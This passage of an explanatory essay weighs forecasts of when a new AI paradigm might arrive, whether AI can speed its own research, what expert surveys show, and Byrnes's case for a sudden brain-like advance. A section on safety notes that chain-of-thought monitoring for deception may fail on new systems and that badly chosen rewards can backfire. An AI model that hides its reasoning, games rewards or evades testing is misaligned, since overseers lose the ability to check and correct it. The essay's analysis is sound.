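Moving a date by a year or two makes little difference to the estimate. Many people would date modern deep learning to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Using that date shortens the wait for a 25% chance only from 5.3 years to 4.7. The size of the missing advance matters much more. Deutsch thinks no advance of the required kind has ever happened, so for him the count would start when the field began, in 1956. The rule then gives a 25% chance within 23 years and a 50% chance within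 70.

Alexander also assumes that one advance is enough. Suppose AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, perhaps one for lasting learning and one for long-term planning, and researchers can't start on the second until they have the first. If the wait for each follows the same odds, the chance of having both is about 4% within three years and about 18% within nine, compared with 25% and 50% for a single advance. If researchers can work on both at once, the chances are about 6% and 25%.

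The rule is meant for cases where one knows only how long the wait has been, so it gives the same odds to a field with a hundred researchers as to one with a million. Alexander recognises that the next idea may be harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first, but he replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has grown unusually fast, so he expects the next advance sooner than the rule predicts.

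His reply fits the history of other industries, where steady progress has required more and more research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But the reply holds only while the research effort keeps growing. The same paper cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year. Even if its staff only doubled each year, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 5 million in ten years.

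Others use what they know about the field instead of a general rule. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Foom and Doom 1*, one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. He argued that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time and still haven't found its main algorithm. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. He put the cost of one such run at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. He thought such reasons alone justified a chance of no more than about 25% that a much better paradigm would arrive within ten years. For the same period, Alexander's rule gives 53% if the field needs another transformer and 38% if it needs another deep learning.

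### From an idea to a working system

A new idea takes time to become a useful product. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company that found a better method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a model with as much computation as necessary.

This works if the new method runs well on the chips in those data centres. They are best at doing large multiplications in parallel, and the transformer succeeded in large part because it relies on these. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, in which an idea may beat a better one because it suits the available machines.

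A model that learns separately from each user would be slower to run for many users at once. If its weights take up 140 gigabytes and the hardware can read 3,500 gigabytes a second from memory, reading all the weights takes 0.04 seconds. One reading can give 100 users their next token if they share the same weights, but if each user's copy is different, the hardware needs 100 readings, which take 4 seconds. Developers could reduce the delay by storing only small differences between the copies, but that would limit how much each copy could learn. A method that needs months of experience in the physical world would add a delay that more chips can't remove.

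Alexander also has an argument that doesn't depend on dates. He thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, and then progress to resume at its old rate. The best forecast would then be to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it.

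That would be a good forecast if scores stopped rising without the missing ability. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the total score doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. A company could see record results every few months and have little reason to look for a method of lasting learning. It might also reject the right method after a small trial if, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, some methods show their advantage only at large scale.

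### Could AI systems find the missing idea?

Alexander expects progress to speed up further once AI systems contribute to research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

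eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing.

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the index is better evidence of rapid change than of the exact share.

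Neither company's figures show whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Better algorithms produce better models, which help researchers improve the algorithms further. Whether the acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round.

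If past trends hold, better algorithms that make training 2.7 times as efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have recently both grown about threefold a year. To keep up that pace, a 6.5-point gain would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

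The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and Claude's score has since risen by 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. At the 9% rate, 6.5 points make research only 1.75 times as productive, and the acceleration fades unless the company adds people and chips.

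Cunningham and his co-authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But they think the benefit per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forecasts differ widely. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

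Faster research would not necessarily produce a new paradigm. AI systems probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall once the steps AI can't improve take up most of the time. For example, if a training run has two 50-day stages and AI makes the first ten times as fast but can't improve the second, the run still takes 55 days.

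Experiments could also cause delays, because an AI system that proposed a thousand new architectures would still need chips to test them. The paper cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

AI agents could plausibly keep raising benchmark scores but do less well at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. They could run experiments but made no real progress on the research questions. There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. An agent trying only to raise a score might also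 find a method for learning during use, because such a method would raise the score.

### What experts say about scaling and about dates

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a finding about large language models, although the question covered all current approaches. The question was also about scaling up, so someone who expected today's methods to reach AGI after a few improvements could have answered "unlikely".

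The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% worked at universities and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AAAI (2025) let participants choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose the one on AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% would be a share of about 150 people, who may have had stronger views on AGI than the other participants.

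The answers are also old for this field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The article mentioned that GPT-5 had failed to appear, but OpenAI released it that August. Russell's deeper objection is that current networks can represent some concepts only as huge, patchy approximations. He cites Go programs that play far better than any professional but lose to ordinary players who know their blind spots. That objection may still hold, but many of the 76% might answer differently after the results of 2026.

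In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which used a very demanding definition of AGI, the median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and expected it around 2050 if it does arrive by then. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The research group AI Impacts found that the wording of such questions can change the answer by decades. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

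None of these surveys asked how much later AGI would come if it needed a new method. A researcher could say that scaling won't produce AGI and still expect AGI by 2040, because she thinks somebody will find a better method by then. So we can't infer a late date from the 76%, or infer from a forecast of 2050 that experts think AGI needs a new method.

### Safety work that might not carry over

A change of method could also make some AI safety work obsolete. Researchers now look for signs of deception or dangerous plans in a model's chain of thought. They could not do this with a system that reasons in lists of numbers, as Pathway's BDH-CQ does, unless they learned to interpret the numbers.

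Developers also guide today's models with principles in plain English. In AAAI's example, a model is told to choose the response that sounds most like what a peaceful and wise person such as Gandhi might say. This works because the model's training data includes a great deal about Gandhi. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as Sutton proposes, might be unable to interpret the instruction. Its developers would have to express what they want as a reward, and a badly chosen reward can backfire, as in Silver and Sutton's example of the fitness agent.

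Developers would also learn less from testing a model before release if it kept learning afterward. It could fail a test of breaking into computers and then learn how a month later. Developers would have to repeat the tests for as long as anyone used the model.

Other precautions depend less on how the AI system works. An isolated computer can contain a transformer or another kind of system, and outside auditors can inspect any company. Researchers can also train a probe on the internal numbers of any network, though for a new kind of network they would have to work out again what those numbers mean. Less would be lost if today's methods work poorly anyway, and AAAI's panel calls current ways of making AI systems do what people want "extremely brittle".

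### Byrnes's case for a sudden advance

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". He expects it to far exceed people at nearly everything no more than two years after it still seemed irrelevant to AGI. He also thinks it would be much more dangerous than language models.

His argument starts from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a single learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that taught itself farming, science and computing without any redesign. The genome is small, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. He thinks that once researchers understand it, they will need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes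 millions of person-years.

Byrnes expects the jump to be sudden because a brain-like system would not start by imitating human text. Imitation gives language models useful abilities early, but he thinks it limits them to roughly what humans already know. A system that learns from scratch would look useless for a long time, because language models would already do everything it could do. Once it surpassed them, its method would not depend on human examples, and nothing in that method would limit it to the human level. He says AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

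He also guesses that such a system could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. Governments might be able to monitor a few companies with giant data centres, but not the tens of thousands of people who could train such a system. He therefore considers most current plans for regulating AGI only slightly helpful. He worries that campaigns against language models encourage researchers who are trying to replace them with something more powerful.

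In a reply below the essay, a critic argues that weaker versions would come first. Developers would probably combine them with language models and run them in large data centres. Someone would use a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He adds that the main idea behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years to develop. He also estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

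That last estimate weakens Byrnes's case only if the critic is right about the data centres. If one gaming card is enough for human-level AI, a company could easily find 300, but if the first version takes up most of a company's chips, multiplying its computation by 300 could take years. Byrnes offers little support for his one-card figure in the essay, and nobody can check it before the method exists. The brain shows that a physical system can learn what people learn while using about as much power as a dim light bulb, but the first machine to do so may be far less efficient.

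The disagreement affects how much warning safety researchers would get. If Byrnes is right, they would have to prepare for brain-like AI while it still does nothing impressive. He points out that even 25 years is not long for a problem of this size. If his critic is right, they would have a year or more to test their methods on weaker systems of the same kind.
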